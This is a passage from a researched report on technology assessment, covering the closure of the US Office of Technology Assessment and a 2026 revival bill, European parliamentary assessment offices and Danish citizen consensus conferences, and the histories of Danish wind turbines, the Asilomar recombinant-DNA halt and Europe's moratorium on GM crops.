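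These cases may understate the office's influence. Former staff say that it sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill or do nothing, and such decisions leave few traces. Its reports could also remain useful for a long time. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez accident, the office reissued its 1975 study of tanker safety and oil spills, which suggests that the analysis was still useful and the problem had not been solved.

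### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers of Congress after promising to cut the cost of running it. The next summer the House voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, with $15 million to pay for them. The Senate voted 54 to 45 against an attempt to save the office. As COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported, negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to abolish it altogether. The office closed on 29 September 1995.

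Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, argue that the closure was mainly symbolic. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, wanted to abolish an agency to give Republicans the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. The best evidence for this is that David Mason of the Heritage Foundation told a House committee that the office did "good work and useful work" but still recommended abolishing it. Some Democrats agreed that Congress could not afford it, including Senator Harry Reid, who called it "a luxury". Congress also cut staff elsewhere. By 1996 House committees had a third fewer people than in 1994, and the General Accounting Office had a fifth fewer.

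Partisan resentment also played a part. Many Republicans remembered the missile defence reports, which Senator Jesse Helms had called "pernicious and distorted", and believed that the office gave liberal policies a scientific gloss. The 1993 staff review gives this complaint a little support. It found no bias towards either party, but it found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports, and only a few of the reports offered options for less federal intervention. But Republicans such as Grassley, Houghton and Ted Stevens were among the office's firmest defenders. Resentment helps to explain why the leadership chose this agency, but not why it wanted to abolish one at all.

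A third complaint was that the office was slow. A full report took 24 months on average, as long as a Congress lasts. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that the office had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". Julie Gorte, a former staff member, replied that it worked on "termites in the basement" and not on the "wolf at the door", meaning slow-moving problems rather than urgent ones. That is a reasonable defence for many of its subjects, but congressional staff of both parties told the 1993 reviewers that reports sometimes arrived too late for the legislation the staff were working on.

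Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, admitted that the office had done a good job but argued that it duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which could take over from it. In *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the office wrote that the Congressional Research Service gave rapid information and the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes, while it provided deeper technical analysis itself. Later events support the office's view. The General Accounting Office, which Congress renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, whereas the old office had published between 20 and 30 reports in a typical year.

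Opponents had complained of duplication in the original debate of 1972, and a Senate subcommittee chairman did so again in 1979. Complaints about slowness were also old. The office had survived both complaints while Democrats controlled the House. In 1995, however, the majority needed something to cut, and the office had few allies with the power to protect it.

### Neutrality and demand

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who published a book on the office in 1996, explained its neutrality as a strategy for survival. An adviser who serves one president gains by supporting him, but the office served dozens of committees and had both parties on its board. Anyone it offended could damage it, so it did best by taking nobody's side. The strategy also included offering options and keeping a low profile. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, Bimber wrote that the office typically worked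 in "comparatively obscure fields", where it helped committees to frame issues.

Erica Goldman looks at the same history from the point of view of the users. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), she uses a distinction from David Cash, William Clark and their colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice affects decisions only when it has three qualities:

- Credibility: the people it is meant for believe that the evidence and reasoning are sound.
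- Legitimacy: they accept that the advisers produced it fairly and considered the interests of those affected.
- Salience: it deals with a question they currently face, in time to be of use.

Goldman thinks that the office earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, and that it closed because too few members ever used it.

Her argument fits the ordinary members of Congress better than the committees. Only chairmen, the board and the director could start a study, and the many new members who arrived in 1995 hardly knew that the office existed and had little reason to defend it. The committees, by contrast, made more requests than the office could meet, though it served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year. Fazio told the House that 85 percent of the office's major reports in the previous year had come from bipartisan requests. The office was often salient to a chairman writing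 a bill, at least when the report came in time. The 1994 election removed those chairmen, and the new leadership then weakened the committees, so the office's main users lost their power just when it needed their support.

Legitimacy was also less secure than Goldman suggests. The office was most salient on missile defence, and many Republicans stopped trusting it over that subject. Cash and his colleagues found that most efforts to increase one of the three qualities reduce the others, and the missile defence dispute fits that pattern. Bimber and Goldman can therefore both be right. Neutrality and obscure subjects protected the office from its enemies through the 1980s, but they left most members of Congress with no reason to care whether it survived.

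### What replaced it

Congress returned to technology assessment in 2001, when it told the General Accounting Office to spend up to $500,000 on a trial. The office consulted 35 outside experts for a study of fingerprint scanning and other biometric technologies for border control. Further studies followed, and in 2019 the agency, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, set up a permanent unit called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The unit planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140, and its subjects have included AI.

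The unit belongs to a large agency that Congress uses constantly, which gives it better protection than the old office had. It also inherits the habits of auditors, who mostly examine what has already happened. Mosher raised this objection in 1972, when he opposed giving technology assessment to the General Accounting Office because it examined things "after the water is over the dam". As of 2020 the unit had no law of its own and relied on instructions attached to annual spending bills. Graves and Schuman thought it had shown competence. They proposed that it take on most of the old office's work, with a small new office beside it to look further ahead.

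Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do so, but the final spending act included no money for it. Several bills to revive the office have also failed.

The latest attempt to revive the OTA is H.R. 10946, which would create a Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced it at the end of October 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and three other Democrats. Its supporters cite AI as a reason for the office. In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn argues that lobbyists for AI companies are circulating draft bills in a Congress with too little expertise of its own to judge them. Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions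 within two weeks and coordinate with the GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. It would also report on important trends in science and technology, perhaps with the help of scientists on leave for up to a year.

The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness and could attract the ordinary members whom the original office never reached. But two weeks is too short to assemble a panel of people who disagree, hold workshops and send a draft out for review. This process was the main source of the original office's credibility. Two weeks is also the timetable of the Congressional Research Service, where, one employee told The New Atlantis, a task of about that length used to count as a "major project". An office that mostly answered questions at that speed could be accused of duplicating the Service's work. The reports on trends could follow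 the slower method, although a visiting scientist would stay only half as long as an average report used to take.

The bill specifies no funding. Supporters most recently requested $6 million, less than a fifth of the old office's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. When Will reported on the bill on 2 November, it had been introduced but had not advanced. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

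## European parliamentary offices and citizen panels: surveys and comparisons

By the time Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, several European parliaments had followed its example and set up their own offices. *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad* says that these offices continue its tradition but differ from it in organisation, methods and mission. Some of them advise their parliaments and also try to start public debates, which was never the American office's job. In 1990 they formed a network, European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA), which now has 14 full members. Researchers can compare the offices' designs, and some offices have asked legislators how they use the reports.

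### Three ways to set up an office

The German parliament, the Bundestag, set up its technology assessment office in 1990 and contracts a research institute in Karlsruhe to run it. *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo, 2026), an interview with the office's director, describes this kind of work as advice on public policy around a technology, such as safety standards, research funding and effects on jobs. The staff do not try to influence engineers directly. Members of parliament propose the subjects. In one round they suggested close to 70, and the office had capacity for 12, according to the 2017 edition of EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, in which each office describes its own work.

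The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands grew out of the organisation that launched constructive technology assessment. It is independent, largely sets its own programme, and addresses the press and the public as well as parliament. One of its projects, on the trade in human body materials, included a documentary called *Baby for Sale*. Talk shows took up the subject, parliament held a round table, and the cabinet adopted an official position. Government bodies then began work on legal questions the study had raised. This is influence at the second level, a political decision, though the account is the institute's own.

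Denmark's parliament created a Board of Technology as a temporary body in 1986 and made it permanent in 1995. Parliament expected the board to inform public debate about technology as well as advise politicians. The board became known for involving ordinary citizens.

Practitioners from 12 institutes compared such arrangements in TAMI (Technology Assessment in Europe; between Method and Impact), a project funded by the European Commission. The Europäische Akademie (2004), a German research institute, published the results in a book edited by Michael Decker and Miltos Ladikas. The practitioners concluded that an office that waits for requests has little control over its subjects and timing, while one that sets its own programme may study things no legislator is working on, and they considered both extremes undesirable.

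Nentwich's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment Institutions and Practices* compares 15 institutions on points such as legal status, funding, how they choose topics and the role of members of parliament. It is a good guide to the variety of designs, but it cannot establish which design has the most influence, because each country has only one or two offices and the countries differ in many other ways.

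### Offices that closed

The Danish state abolished the Board of Technology as a public body in June 2012, and its staff continued as a foundation funded by commissions. The board wrote in the 2013 edition of the EPTA table that this happened because Danish politics had split into left and right blocs over the previous ten years. The parties negotiated less, so they had less use for independent assessments, and requests for parliamentary hearings fell sharply. The foundation expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) a year. Parliament later hired it to run a citizens' assembly on climate policy, according to Pakhuis de Zwijger's *The Danish approach*, and it now calls itself Democracy X.

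The German state of Baden-Württemberg had already closed its academy for technology assessment, probably the largest such institute in Europe, to save money. The Europäische Akademie book cites the closure as an example of how vulnerable institutes outside parliaments are to budget cuts. Belonging to a parliament offers limited protection, since the American office was part of its legislature and still closed, and the Flemish parliament closed its own institute in 2012.

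Other parliaments, including those of Spain and Luxembourg, have since set up offices. The European Union funded a four-year project, PACITA, to help technology assessment spread. PACITA's *Final Report Summary* describes methods ranging from expert studies to consultations with citizens. Within the project, van Est, Nentwich and colleagues mapped how the offices connect parliament, government, science and society, and found that "parliamentary" assessment was much broader than its name suggests. PACITA also studied the prospects for offices in seven countries and regions that had none, including Ireland, Hungary and Portugal. None of the seven is a full member of the network today, although bodies in Portugal, Lithuania and French-speaking Belgium have joined as associates.

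### Reading a report, citing it and voting differently

There is good evidence that parliamentarians read the short briefings from Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. In a 2009 survey of 50 parliamentarians, over 80 percent had used the briefings more than once in the past year. About 220 members of the House of Commons, roughly a third, had asked to receive every one. The survey covered fewer than one in twenty members of the two houses, and those who liked the briefings may have been more willing to answer.

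In 2014 the European Parliament's technology assessment office surveyed the 15 members of its supervisory panel and some parliamentary staff. Respondents considered the office credible but wanted it to promote itself better among members outside the panel. The panel members had volunteered to oversee the office, so they were likely to think well of it.

The evidence that parliaments cite the offices' work comes from the offices' own records. The Rathenau Institute reports that parliamentary documents quote most of its projects. The German office counts how many committees put its reports on their agendas, and the number has grown. Laws can't be used to track citations because they almost never name the studies behind them.

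Neither kind of evidence shows that a member voted differently because of a report. In the EPTA table, the European Parliament's office acknowledges that it still needs an objective way to assess its effect on decisions. An office could learn something by sending a briefing to a random half of its mailing list before a vote and comparing how the two halves voted. But parties usually tell their members how to vote, so a report is more likely to matter earlier, when a few committee members are working out their party's position. Only interviews or private records would reveal that earlier influence.

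The older studies reviewed in the Europäische Akademie book, based on interviews with assessors and policymakers, found the same gap. Politicians used assessments to understand a problem and its connections to other areas of policy, not as instructions. One reason is that a good assessment usually complicates a decision by raising side effects, uncertainties and other people's objections. Assessors also compete with lobbyists, of whom there were roughly 10,000 at the EU's institutions in Brussels around the time of the project.

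### Nine types of impact

TAMI's participants therefore defined impact broadly, as any change in what the people involved in a debate about technology know, think or do. They distinguished impact from success, which depends on an organisation's own expectations and may mean only survival, and from resonance, which is any visible reaction, such as a mention in a newspaper. Their classification sorts 21 possible roles of an assessment into nine types.

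| Subject | Raising knowledge | Forming opinions | Prompting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Setting out technical options and their consequences | Putting an issue on the agenda, stimulating debate, offering scenarios | Further study, or new aims for policy |
| Society | Showing who disagrees and why | Making opponents reflect, ending a deadlock, building trust | New ways of making decisions, or a wider public debate |
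| Policy | Exploring aims and assessing existing policies | Widening the range of policies under discussion, judging them in debate, giving people a fair hearing | Ruling out options, introducing an innovation, passing a law |

Fourteen of the 21 roles fall under knowledge and opinion, the first of the four levels of influence. Most of the other seven correspond to a political decision, and two of those consist of more study or debate. "Introducing an innovation" could reach the third level, the design of a product. No role corresponds to a technology's whole trajectory.

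The practitioners illustrated each role with an example from an office, so the table shows what has happened, but not how often. They considered the last column largely beyond an assessor's control. They thought a project could aim to inform people or bring opponents together, but that politicians would consider it improper for a project to try to get a particular law passed.

### The consensus conference, step by step

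The Danish board's best-known method tries to bring citizens' views to politicians directly. As Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, explains, the board adapted it from an American practice of the 1970s in which panels of medical experts met to agree on the value of a treatment. The Danes replaced the experts on the panel with lay people. The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), which the American researcher Richard Sclove wrote for the Washington think tank, describes the procedure:

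1. The board chooses a topic that parliament will soon discuss. It should be broader than the toxicity of one chemical and narrower than a national environmental strategy. A steering committee of people with different interests, such as an industrial researcher and a trade unionist, oversees the work.
2. The board advertises in newspapers or writes to a random sample of 2,000 people. Between 100 and 200 reply with a letter about themselves, and the board selects about 15. They vary in background and have no special knowledge of the topic or particular interest in it.
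3. The panel meets for a weekend with a neutral facilitator, discusses a background paper and begins to write its own questions. The board then looks for experts who can answer them, including specialists in ethics and representatives of industry, unions and environmental groups.
4. At a second weekend the panel reads more and refines the questions. The experts prepare answers in plain language.
5. A four-day public forum opens in the parliament building. On the first day each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes. On the second the panel cross-examines them, and then they leave.
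6. The panel writes its report by the end of the third day, recording what its members agree on and where they still differ. Board staff help with editing but do not control the content.
7. On the last day the experts may correct factual errors but may not comment on the conclusions. The panel then presents the report at a national press conference in the parliament building.

The board publicised the results and paid for local meetings, including more than 600 on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Goodin and Dryzek (2006) report in *Deliberative Impacts* that parliament and the parties had no legal duty to reply to a panel, but people expected them to.

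The reports are 15 to 30 pages long. In 1992 a panel on genetically engineered animals worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects, and that modified animals might displace wild species. It saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping modified cows in fenced fields, and it supported freezing sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity.

Fifteen volunteers cannot represent a population statistically. Even if the board drew them at random, a view held by one Dane in ten would be missing from about a fifth of panels. The method is better suited to finding which arguments convince people who have had time to study a question. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a recent evaluation, notes that panels do not reach consensus by majority vote or bargaining.

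### What Danish politicians did with the reports

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) studied the conferences' impact through a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament, long interviews with some of them, and a representative opinion poll of the public. In 1995 about 35 percent of Danes knew of the conferences, a high figure for a method of technology assessment. The members he interviewed were generally appreciative, and several kept conference reports on their office shelves. Joss concluded that participation worked as a facilitating mechanism, a more modest claim than that panels steer policy.

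The evidence of actual decisions comes mostly from Sclove. He credits the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing parliament on three occasions:

- It limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance.
- It excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme.
- It banned the irradiation of food, except for dry spices.

The second decision is the easiest to connect with a panel, because it followed a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Goodin and Dryzek quote the same list but warn that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive, since the government might have made the same decisions anyway. All three decisions would count as second-level influence.

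There is one report of influence at the third level. After the 1992 panel criticised the design of animals to suit industrial farming but supported genetic engineering for incurable diseases, the Danish company Novo Nordisk reviewed its research strategy and decided to concentrate on work the public was more likely to accept, such as producing drugs in animals. The company had a commercial reason to listen because the panel gave it information about its future market.

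Sclove also cites a 1991 European Commission study which found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their country's biotechnology policies. The conferences and local debates may have helped, but Danes may simply have liked the strict gene technology law their country passed in 1986.

### Panels in America and Britain

The first American consensus conference, on telecommunications and the future of democracy, took place near Boston in April 1997. The organisers, led by Sclove's Loka Institute, followed the Danish procedure with 15 lay people. David Guston, who later developed anticipatory governance, evaluated the conference in 1999. He looked for effects on policy, general thinking, the training of knowledgeable people, and the exchange between experts and lay members. He found no effect on policy, and the clearest benefits went to the participants, who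 learned from taking part.

This was partly because Congress had passed a major telecommunications law in February 1996, 14 months before the panel met, and no public body had asked for the panel's advice.

Britain's *GM Nation?* debate in June 2003 was much larger. The government paid for it to find out what the public thought of growing genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, and an independent board ran it. The debate included about 675 open meetings. Because such meetings attract people with strong opinions, the organisers also recruited ten smaller groups, each of which met for two full days a fortnight apart.

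People in both kinds of meeting were uneasy about GM crops, and few supported growing them commercially soon. Participants mistrusted the government and multinational companies, and their attitudes hardened the more they engaged with the subject. A survey by the academics who evaluated the debate suggested that outright opposition was less common in the wider population than in the open meetings.

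The government replied that it had weighed the evidence and would continue to judge each crop separately. It also promised mandatory labelling and measures to let GM and conventional crops coexist. Goodin and Dryzek read this as a partial success for the debate, because ministers had hoped to move policy in favour of GM crops but failed. Many participants were cynical about the exercise and assumed from the start that the government would take little notice.

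### What Denmark had

The different results abroad fit the findings of EUROPTA, a comparison of 16 participatory assessments in Europe. Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, reports that the state of the public debate and the organiser's standing mattered most for whether an assessment found resonance. Assessments did better when the parties to an issue had not yet taken firm positions than when a decision was imminent and interest groups had settled their views. They also did better when the organiser had a defined role in advising politicians and worked in a country where politicians were used to consulting the public.

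| | Denmark, late 1980s | United States, 1997 | Britain, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | A board set up by parliament | A nonprofit and its partners | An independent board paid by the government |
| Link to a decision | Parliament was expected to respond | None | The government had to decide on GM crops |
| State of the debate | Fairly early for gene technology | After the main law had passed | Late, with firm positions on both sides |
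| Result | Three decisions credited to panels | No effect on policy | New measures on labelling and coexistence, same approval system |

Denmark had both advantages. The American panel lacked an official organiser, and the British debate had one but came too late. The study covers 16 cases, all judged by people who organise such events, so it suggests that these factors matter but doesn't prove it. The contrast between the Dutch protein-food meetings and van Merkerk's workshops is consistent with the idea that a link to decision-makers helps.

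In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker compared consensus conferences on the same topic, GM food, in Denmark, France and the United States. The role of the panels varied with the political system. Danish institutions used them as part of policymaking, the French government managed its panel from above, and American campaigners used them to press their case.

Danish panels may also have seemed influential partly because politicians already agreed with them. According to *Promethean elites encounter precautionary publics*, citizen panels on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland were consistently more cautious than the governing elites, who tended to trust technology to solve problems. Danish leaders were different, because many already believed that economic growth and environmental protection could go together. The only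 strong evidence against this explanation would be a panel that won a policy the governing parties had opposed.

Elsewhere, governments sometimes made sure a panel could have no effect. The premier of New South Wales reportedly promised the drinks industry that he would not introduce a deposit on bottles and cans, whatever a citizens' jury on the subject recommended.

Hennen argues that critics who call participation pointless expect too much of it. Its direct influence on decisions is usually minimal, he writes, but so is that of expert advice. He adds that academics organised many of the disappointing cases in the literature without a public mandate. This is a fair defence of participation as a form of advice, but it implies that citizens who want to change a technology would also need some other means.

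### Is assessment neutral?

Offices depend on a reputation for impartiality. The Swiss office says it needs one to keep the support of all parties, and a member of the British parliament said in the 2009 survey that independence was the key thing about its briefings. Bruce Bimber thought neutrality had kept the American office open for two decades.

Several scholars deny that strict neutrality is possible. The Europäische Akademie book gives the example of a planned bridge. An assessor can compare a suspension bridge with a drawbridge, or ask whether people need a bridge at all when a ferry might do. Both studies could be accurate and fair to every engineer involved, but the choice between them affects who is likely to get what they want. The assessor also has to decide which consequences to count and how to weigh a quicker journey against a damaged riverbank.

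Sclove adds in the Wilson Center report that a panel of experts who disagree can still share a bias. They tend to be well paid and highly educated, they often want more funding and less regulation for their field, and they have the most authority when a dispute stays technical. He thinks this is why the American office handled costs and safety competently but was weaker on ethics and effects on social life.

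Armin Grunwald, the head of the German office, has argued since 1999 that technology assessment suffers from a "normative deficit" when its practitioners present it as purely descriptive, because they then never have to justify the values they rely on. Pierre Delvenne and Céline Parotte of the University of Liège went further in a 2019 article, *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, arguing that every assessment contains political commitments and that doing assessment is a way of doing politics. Rinie van Est of the Rathenau Institute wrote the same year that parliamentary assessment plays a political role in a democracy and that its practitioners should think openly about that role.

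Politicians and critics disagree less about neutrality than they seem to, because they mean different things by it. Politicians mostly want assessors to be non-partisan, taking no party's side and giving each a fair hearing. Critics mostly attack the claim that assessors are free of values, but an assessor can be non-partisan without being value-free. In the model that Hennen takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, politicians and scientists examine each other's assumptions, with the public taking part, instead of politicians simply requesting facts from scientists or leaving decisions to them.

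*Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) describes a 2003 Danish consensus conference on the use of economics in environmental policy. Lay members questioned economists in public, and the economists had to defend the value judgements in their methods. A committee reading a finished cost-benefit report would have had no chance to question them.

However, when an office is open about its values, opponents of an unwelcome report can quote the admission against it. The American office made lasting enemies with its studies of missile defence even though it claimed to be objective. An office can reduce the risk by publishing its reasons for choosing a question and by giving results under several sets of values. For the bridge, one calculation would put journey times first and another would put the river first, and politicians would then have to say which they prefer.

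## Wind turbines, gene splicing and modified crops compared

The fourth level of influence is a change in the path of a whole technology, not just of one project. Such a change takes decades and involves many countries, so workshops and surveys cannot capture it and the evidence has to come from history. Wind power, gene splicing and genetically modified crops are useful cases because people deliberately tried to change the path of each one, and enough time has passed to see the results.

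### Small Danish turbines and large research machines

After the 1973 oil embargo, several governments funded research on wind power. The US Department of Energy and NASA expected electric utilities to be the buyers, so they hired aerospace companies such as Boeing and General Electric to build very large turbines. West Germany also built a very large turbine, Growian. In Denmark, craftsmen and opponents of nuclear power began with machines that a farmer could buy. Gipe and Möllerström (2022) compiled the records of both kinds of turbine in *An overview of the history of wind turbine development*.

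| Turbine | Country and date | Rotor diameter | Power | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riisager | Denmark, 1976 | 10 m | 22 kW | Hundreds of derivatives sold |
| Vestas V15 | Denmark, 1981 | 15 m | 55 kW | Thousands sold, with later variants |
| Mod-1 | United States, 1979 | 61 m | 2,000 kW | No recorded operating hours |
| Mod-2, California | United States, 1982 | 91 m | 2,500 kW | About 8,700 hours in six years |
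| Growian | West Germany, 1983 | 100 m | 3,000 kW | 420 hours in four years |

American engineers had noticed a noise problem on a smaller prototype but did not correct it before General Electric built the Mod-1, whose noise disturbed people in the valleys below. The Danes took smaller steps and fixed their mistakes sooner. In autumn 1978 two small turbines spun out of control and were destroyed. Erik Grove-Nielsen, who had made the blades, stopped production. By winter he was selling blades with tips that swung out to brake the rotor when it turned too fast.

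Denmark also spent far less on wind research than the United States or Germany. Garud and Karnøe (2003), in *Bricolage versus breakthrough*, put American spending at about $486 million between 1974 and 1992. Three quarters of it went to large turbines, and none of it produced a viable design. The International Association for Energy Economics (IAEE) gives $53 million for Denmark over the same years. Neij and Andersen (2012), in *A Comparative Assessment of Wind Turbine Innovation and Diffusion Policies*, put early American spending at more than 20 times Denmark's, so estimates of the ratio vary. They estimate that Germany spent €227 million up to 1990 and Denmark €47 million.

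Garud and Karnøe call the Danish approach to wind turbines bricolage, which means making do with the skills and materials at hand, and the American one breakthrough, an attempt to leap to an advanced design. In their account, many people shaped the Danish path, and their accumulated contributions gradually limited what each of them could do next.

### What the Danish state did

A test station for wind turbines opened at the Risø National Laboratory in 1978. From 1979 the Danish government paid buyers 30 percent of a turbine's price if Risø had approved the model. (Heymann and Nielsen (2013), in *Hybridization of Electric Utility Regimes*, date the approval scheme to 1991, but they may mean a later, more formal version.) The station published comparative tests and advised manufacturers on improvements. The turbine owners' association collected monthly output figures for every turbine in the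 country, so farmers could check which makes worked before buying. The subsidy fell to 10 percent by 1988 and ended in 1989, according to Sovacool and Sawin (2010) in *Creating Technological Momentum*.

Danish officials subsidized any approved turbine and let buyers choose. This partly addresses a worry raised by Arthur's model of lock-in, that a government must back a design before it knows which one deserves support. The officials also financed a few large research turbines of their own, which ran better than most foreign ones but did not become the commercial design.

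The Netherlands is the most informative comparison with Denmark. It also introduced subsidies and, in 1981, a test station, but Dutch officials wanted manufacturers to compete and gave them no advice on improving their turbines. Of the 10 to 15 Dutch manufacturers active in the early 1980s, one remained in 2000. That year Denmark had 2,340 megawatts of wind power and the Netherlands had 442.

American taxpayers paid for much of the Danish success. Federal and state tax credits covered half the cost of a wind farm in California, and the state installed more than 95 percent of the world's new turbines between 1981 and 1985. The credits rewarded investment whether or not the machines produced electricity. In 1985, 38 percent of the American-made turbines worked properly, compared with 98 percent of the Danish ones. Danish companies held half the world market that year and still supplied 45 percent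 of the world's capacity in 1990, after the Californian boom had collapsed. Their basic design of three blades facing the wind became the global standard, and the typical commercial machine grew from 65 kilowatts in the early 1980s to about 4,500 in the early 2020s.

Formal assessment does not explain this influence on the trajectory of Danish wind power. The Danish parliament set up its Board of Technology in 1986, when Danish companies had already won their market. The 1995 book that introduced constructive technology assessment has a chapter on Danish turbines, but their makers, owners and testers had learned from one another without organised workshops. The political pressure came mostly from the movement against nuclear power, which grew after Sweden built a reactor 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. Guaranteed sales mattered too. Utilities agreed to buy the electricity, and when the agreement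 broke down in 1992, the government fixed the price at 85 percent of what households paid.

Hendry and Harborne (2011), in *Changing the view of wind power development*, challenge the story that practical craftsmen beat scientists. They argue that science-based research eventually regained its importance and was decisive for long-term success, which is plausible for turbines with 160-metre rotors. The two accounts are compatible if practical experience matters most while a technology is small and mistakes cost little, and formal research matters more as it grows.

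A technology's trajectory also includes who controls it, and Denmark had much less influence on this. Other countries bought the turbines without adopting the ownership pattern that had helped make them popular. In 2001, private individuals owned more than half of Danish wind capacity and cooperatives about a fifth. In the United States in 2007, private companies owned 84 percent and communities about 2 percent.

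### The halt in gene splicing

The gene-splicing case began with scientists' doubts about their own work. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *The DNA Dilemma* in Invention & Technology, he abandoned that part of the research because he could not rule out that escaped bacteria would spread cancer. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer introduced a simpler way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and this allowed many more laboratories to attempt such experiments.

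In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to prepare guidelines and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They had no power to enforce the halt, but scientists largely observed it.

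The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to Time's *Doomsday*, 134 scientists, a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters attended. The lawyers warned the scientists that they could be legally responsible for an accident. The participants agreed that most work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments would need only good laboratory practice, while riskier ones would need a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They also agreed that scientists should not yet do the most dangerous experiments.

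The NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily. The original guidelines lacked an adequate process for revision, so proposals to loosen them could look like violations. Some members of Congress wanted a new regulatory agency instead. The NIH nevertheless relaxed the rules in stages from 1978, and rapidly in the early 1980s, as experience suggested that most of the work was much less dangerous than scientists had feared. The halt and the guidelines probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

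### Whether a short halt counts as steering

A halt of this kind belongs on the middle path. It covered two kinds of experiment rather than the whole field. While it lasted, the organisers had to agree on safe ways of working, and they had set a date for doing so. Laboratories could then resume the research only if they contained it. The later relaxation of these requirements resembles the adaptive cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, which a regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

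But the halt influenced how scientists worked much more than what they worked on. This is influence at the third level, the design of projects, together with a second-level decision by a funder. Without Asilomar, genetic engineering would probably look much the same today, apart from the habit of grading experiments by risk. There had been no formal technology assessment either. As Katja Grace notes in a case study for MIRI, the people who designed the guidelines were mostly scientists, and the technology was only a few years old. It helped that the field was small, the NIH could withhold public grants, and there were almost no products to protect.

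According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. They knew that many participants were worried about the subject, but they feared an alarmist reaction. Their stated reason was that a 1972 treaty already covered such weapons. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was planning secret weapons work with the new techniques.

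The meeting's participants also largely ignored commerce, although Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in late 1974, while the halt was in force. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

The public also had no part in the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt on the riskier experiments at local universities and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board let the work go ahead in early 1977 with some extra safeguards. The process was slower and more contentious than Asilomar, but it gave the laboratories' neighbours a say and led to much the same result.

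The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in a few days. It also left questions about patents, farming and the release of modified organisms for others to settle, and in Europe they proved much harder.

### Europe's moratorium on modified crops

A company that wanted to sell a genetically modified crop in the European Union needed approval under a 1990 directive. The last approval before the moratorium came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the EU had full rules on labelling and on tracing modified ingredients, as ASIL's *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* records. Six other countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach", according to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government chronology. These declarations were enough to stop decisions.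 People call the moratorium de facto because no law imposed it.

European opposition to modified crops had mainly political causes. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The first shipments of modified soya reached Europe that year, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. Campaigners objected, and supermarkets began to remove modified ingredients from their own products.

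Citizen panels may have added a little to the pressure. France held one on modified food in 1998 and Denmark in March 1999, three months before both signed the declaration. But Greece, Italy and Luxembourg also signed it and are not known to have held such panels. Britain held its GM Nation? debate only in 2003, when the moratorium was nearly over.

The EU then wrote the rules that the five governments had demanded. A 2001 directive required a step-by-step assessment of each crop, and 2003 regulations required labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the EU let shops sell a sweetcorn made by the Swiss company Syngenta but did not let farmers plant it.

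By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its panel ruled in 2006 that there had been a general moratorium and that it had caused undue delay. The US trade representative's office counted more than 25 products held up, some of them since 1998. American industry groups put the lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, an article from the EU's research news service, CORDIS. European officials replied that they had made decisions on ten products since the complaint.

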